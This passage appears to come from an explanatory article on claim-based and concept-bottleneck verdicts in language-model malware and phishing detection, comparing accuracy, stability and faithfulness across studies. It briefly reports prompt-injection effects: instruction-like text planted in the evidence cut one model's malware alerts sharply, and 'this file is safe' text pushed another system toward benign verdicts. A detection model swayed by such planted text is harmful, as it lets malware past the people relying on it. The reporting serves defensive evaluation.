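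Koh and colleagues trained their models on examples in which people had labelled both the concepts and the right answer. MARS has no such training for its claims, and its rule is hand-written.

With the bottleneck, the average error on the X-rays was slightly smaller than an ordinary network's. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5 per cent of photographs of 200 bird species, while bottleneck models that learned the concepts separately from the species misidentified about 24 per cent. When Koh and colleagues trained both steps together, so that the concepts could adapt to the final task, the error fell to 19.9 per cent.

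That improvement may weaken the concepts' meaning. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes *leakage*, in which the values meant to represent the concepts also carry other information. For instance, a score for "curved beak" could rise whenever the model recognises a certain species by its head.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) investigated this on the same bird photographs. Classifiers given only people's concept labels for each photograph identified at most 37.5 per cent of the birds, while published bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. The labels are noisy, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit, but much of the models' accuracy evidently comes from something other than the labelled concepts. In one variant, which passes extra information alongside each concept, blurring the body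 part that a concept named lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases.

MARS allows less leakage, since the rule receives only categories and severities. But the model also controls the number of claims. An overall leaning towards a malware verdict could lead it to list more claims or rate them as more severe, which would raise the score. The claims would still determine the verdict, but that leaning would have shaped them.

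Research on essay marking suggests this could happen. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models' ratings of different qualities of the same essay tended to move together even after a statistical correction for how good the essay was. The average correlation was 0.26, with no credible evidence that it was stronger than among trained human markers. Nobody has measured the same effect in MARS. Researchers could do so by asking for each severity in a separate conversation and comparing the results with those from a single list.

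### The cost in accuracy

Choi compared the claim-based verdicts with direct ones on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Each of six models received the same evidence twice, once to give a verdict and once to list claims for the rule to score. A verdict counted as correct if it called a harmless program benign or a malicious one either suspicious or malicious. The table covers the programs for which both methods produced a usable answer, at least 1,154 for each model.

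| Model | Direct verdict | Verdict from claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

Direct verdicts were more accurate than verdicts computed from claims for every model, and the choice of programs does not plausibly explain any of the differences. On Windows programs, verdicts computed from Gemini's claims flagged only 58 per cent of the malicious ones, while its direct verdicts flagged 99 per cent. Using Gemma's claims instead of its direct verdicts increased the share of malicious programs flagged from 77 to 97 per cent, but also increased the share of harmless programs flagged from 2 to 28 per cent.

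The result may not hold for every model. Gemma3-27B, an older model, scored 16.3 points higher when the verdict was computed from its claims, because its direct verdicts produced so many false alarms. Choi left it out of the main comparison because its provider withdrew it.

Some of the direct verdicts' lead could come from shortcuts. Of the 32-bit Windows programs, 88 per cent were malicious, compared with 14 per cent of the 64-bit ones. A simple classifier given only the processor type, file size, signature and two other superficial features did better on average than the verdicts computed from the claims. A model that gives a direct verdict can use such patterns without mentioning them, whereas in MARS they affect the verdict only if they affect the claims. If shortcuts explained the gap, the direct verdicts' higher accuracy would not be evidence that the model recognised malware better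 that way.

Choi's checks suggest that this is not the main explanation. Direct verdicts still led on average when Choi compared only programs for the same type of processor. They also led for all six models on the 300 programs that were hardest for the simple classifier, by about as much as on the full set. The models could still be using other shortcuts, such as recognising a product's name in the program's text.

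### Repeated runs and hidden indicators

Verdicts computed by the fixed rule were less stable than the models' direct verdicts. Choi ran three of the models ten times on each of 59 programs. The decision whether to raise an alert stayed the same in all ten runs for 89 per cent of the direct verdicts and 77 per cent of the claim-based ones. The rule always gives the same score for the same claims, but the models' claims sometimes varied between runs. When a score was near the threshold, one extra claim or a different severity could change the verdict.

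Removing evidence also reduced detection more for claim-based verdicts than for direct ones. On 182 programs, Choi deleted the indicators that a simple rule-based detector looks for. The share of malicious programs that triggered an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with claims and by 10.0 with direct verdicts. The direct verdicts were probably based partly on other evidence, some of which may not have fitted into a claim with a high weight. Choi edited the stored evidence rather than the programs, so it is unclear how easily a real attacker could achieve the same effect.

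Adding harmless-looking material had the opposite pattern, reducing alerts by 4.4 points for direct verdicts but making no detectable difference to the claims. Text that resembled instructions to the model had little effect on average, but one model, Gemini, was seriously vulnerable to it. When Choi added the text, Gemini lost 28 of the 44 alerts on malicious programs that its claims had led to, while GLM lost none of its 64.

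### What stored claims make possible

MARS keeps the claims, so anyone can repeat the calculation later. Choi recomputed 9,456 verdicts and got the original label every time. These included 2,366 verdicts based on claims from two models that were no longer available. A company can also store a direct verdict, but it can't recompute one without the model.

With stored claims, a company can also change its policy and see the effect on old cases without calling a model again. If analysts decide that network indicators deserve less weight, they can rescore the whole archive and list the verdicts that change. Choi rescored the archive with the policy that MARS uses by default outside the experiment, and only 49.5 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

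The default policy also weakens the link between claims and verdict, because it adds points from a separate set of detection rules. A faithful explanation of its verdicts would have to report those points too.

The claims are not clearly more informative than an ordinary explanation. Choi trained simple classifiers to identify a malicious program's family from different kinds of text. Classifiers using the claims scored between 0.7 points lower and 4.6 points higher than those using the short justifications that the same models wrote for direct verdicts. The claims' main advantage is that they determine the verdict, which the justifications need not do.

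That link doesn't make the claims true. MARS has an optional second step in which a model marks each claim as supported, hypothetical or unsupported. In the experiments these marks did not affect the score, so unsupported claims counted in full. The second step uses the same type of model and the same evidence as the first, so it could repeat the first step's mistakes. No experts checked the claims, so the experiments don't show how many were false.

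If a false claim pushes a harmless program over the threshold, its developer can refute the claim and recalculate the verdict without it.

### The principle or the weights?

The accuracy loss could come from computing the verdict from stated claims at all, because a list of claims leaves out evidence that a direct verdict can use. It could also come from Choi's hand-set weights, or from simply adding up claims when some mean more in combination. For example, packing, which compresses or disguises a program's code, is common in legitimate software but may be more worrying in a program that also sets itself to start whenever the computer does.

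Small adjustments to the rule don't seem to be enough to match the models' direct verdicts. Choi randomly changed all the weights by up to 50 per cent, 200 times, and each model's average result stayed within 2.5 points of the original. Choosing each model's threshold using the right answers gained at most 5.1 points, and direct verdicts still did better for all six models. But these tests kept the same claims, still combined them by addition, and did not search for the best weights.

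In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) provide evidence that learned weights help. They tested 13 mostly small models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model answered one question about whether a program was malware and 32 about specific behaviours. A separate classifier, trained on labelled programs, combined the 32 answers.

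Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen malicious program higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The single verdict question scored between 0.40 and 0.86, depending on the model, and the combined answers scored between 0.91 and 0.98. For all 13 models, a hand-written rule for combining the answers did worse than a trained one.

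The classifier had learned from labelled programs and the models' direct verdicts had not, so this result doesn't show that verdicts from claims are better in general. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that had the same training but received the model's internal representation of the evidence instead of its answers. For CLM-8B, the model that Basciano and colleagues studied most closely, that classifier detected 91 per cent of the malware while flagging about 1 per cent of harmless programs. The classifier that received the 32 answers detected 58 per cent. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from reducing the evidence to answers, at least with these questions.

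Basciano and colleagues' final system, S1Mal, gives its classifier both the model's answers and a score from the model's internal representation. It detects 93 per cent of the malware. Their statement that each decision comes with "the atomic answers behind it" is only partly right, because the answers no longer determine the verdict alone and the score may have decided it.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the task. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text and trained a simple weighted sum on the answers. Compared with having Claude classify the texts directly, this lowered accuracy on news topics from 89.7 to 81.3 per cent, but raised it on emotions from 38.7 to 41.0 per cent and on credit risk from 50.7 to 69.0 per cent. News topics are easy to recognise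 directly, while Claude's direct judgements of credit risk were little better than guesses.

Once the weights are learned, a more complicated rule may add little. In *IDEA* (2026), replacing a weighted model of stated factors with a small neural network raised average accuracy from 66.7 to 67.4 per cent. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), a weighted sum of extracted facts did worse than language models that also had the context of the report, which suggests that the lost context mattered.

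Both causes probably contribute to the loss in MARS, in unknown proportions. Choi's archive would allow a test without another model call. One could learn the weights from the stored claims for some programs, allow pairs of categories to interact, and test the new rule on the remaining programs. If the new rule matched the direct verdicts, the hand-written rule caused the loss. If it fell well short, the claims probably lacked the necessary information.

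When weights are learned, a reason may be faithful but reveal little about the threat. Basciano and colleagues added a line to the evidence whenever a program contained text addressed to an analyst, such as a claim that the file was safe. Such text should arouse suspicion, and someone setting the weight by hand could have made the line count towards a malicious verdict, but it made S1Mal more likely to call the program benign. The filter that added the line had flagged 17 per cent of harmless files and only 2 per cent of malicious ones.

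### A version for phishing

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a concept bottleneck model to detect phishing e-mails. It checks each e-mail for six concepts, including time pressure, a reported problem and a request to reply, and uses a weighted sum of the six to decide whether the e-mail is fraudulent. It was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

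They then had 363 people judge e-mails with different kinds of help. People who saw only the model's label were right 81 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the concepts were right 83 per cent of the time, not a significant difference. When the model was wrong, however, 68 per cent of judgements were right with the concepts and 55 per cent without them (p = 0.047). This is some evidence that seeing the reasons that determined a verdict can help people notice its mistakes. But no group saw plausible reasons that had played no part in the verdict, so the benefit may not depend on the reasons being faithful.

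A similar design for web pages could score claims about the logo, title and colours. The rule would also need to use the address, because Brindlepay's genuine login page has all three of those features.

Let $L$, $T$ and $C$ be 1 if the model claims that the page has Brindlepay's logo, title and colours, and 0 otherwise. With weights chosen for illustration, the brand score is

$$B = 2L + 1.5T + 0.5C$$

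The rule flags a page if $B$ is at least 2, the page asks for a password, and its address is not on a list of Brindlepay's own domains. Ordinary software checks the last two conditions. All the pages in the table ask for a password.

| Page | Claims | $B$ | Brindlepay's address? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake page on the florist's site | Logo, title, colours | 4.0 | No | Yes |
| Same page without the logo | Title, colours | 2.0 | No | Yes |
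| Same page without the logo, in green | Title | 1.5 | No | No |
| Harmless shop that uses the same blue | Colours | 0.5 | No | No |
| Brindlepay's own login page | Logo, title, colours | 4.0 | Yes | No |

For the first page, the warning could truthfully say: "This page asks for a password. Our model reported Brindlepay's logo, title and colours, but the address is not on our list of Brindlepay's addresses." It could add that the logo would have been enough without the title or colours. For the second page, it should say that the verdict depended on the colours, because the title alone would have scored only 1.5.

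The warning should say that the model "reported" the logo, because the logo may not be there. It also cannot say that the model recognised the logo from its appearance, because a model that receives the whole page might read "Brindlepay" in the title and then report the logo as well. The rule would then count the same evidence twice.

Separating the inputs would reduce this problem. One call to the model could receive only the logo image and another only the title, while ordinary software compared the colours with a stored profile. Neither call should receive the address, because a suspicious domain might make the model more willing to report a copied brand. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge criteria one at a time so that an impression of one doesn't affect the others. Withholding the other inputs goes further, because the title then can't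 influence the claim about the logo.

With this arrangement, the warning could truthfully state that the model identified Brindlepay from the logo picture alone, but not what in the picture the model had recognised.
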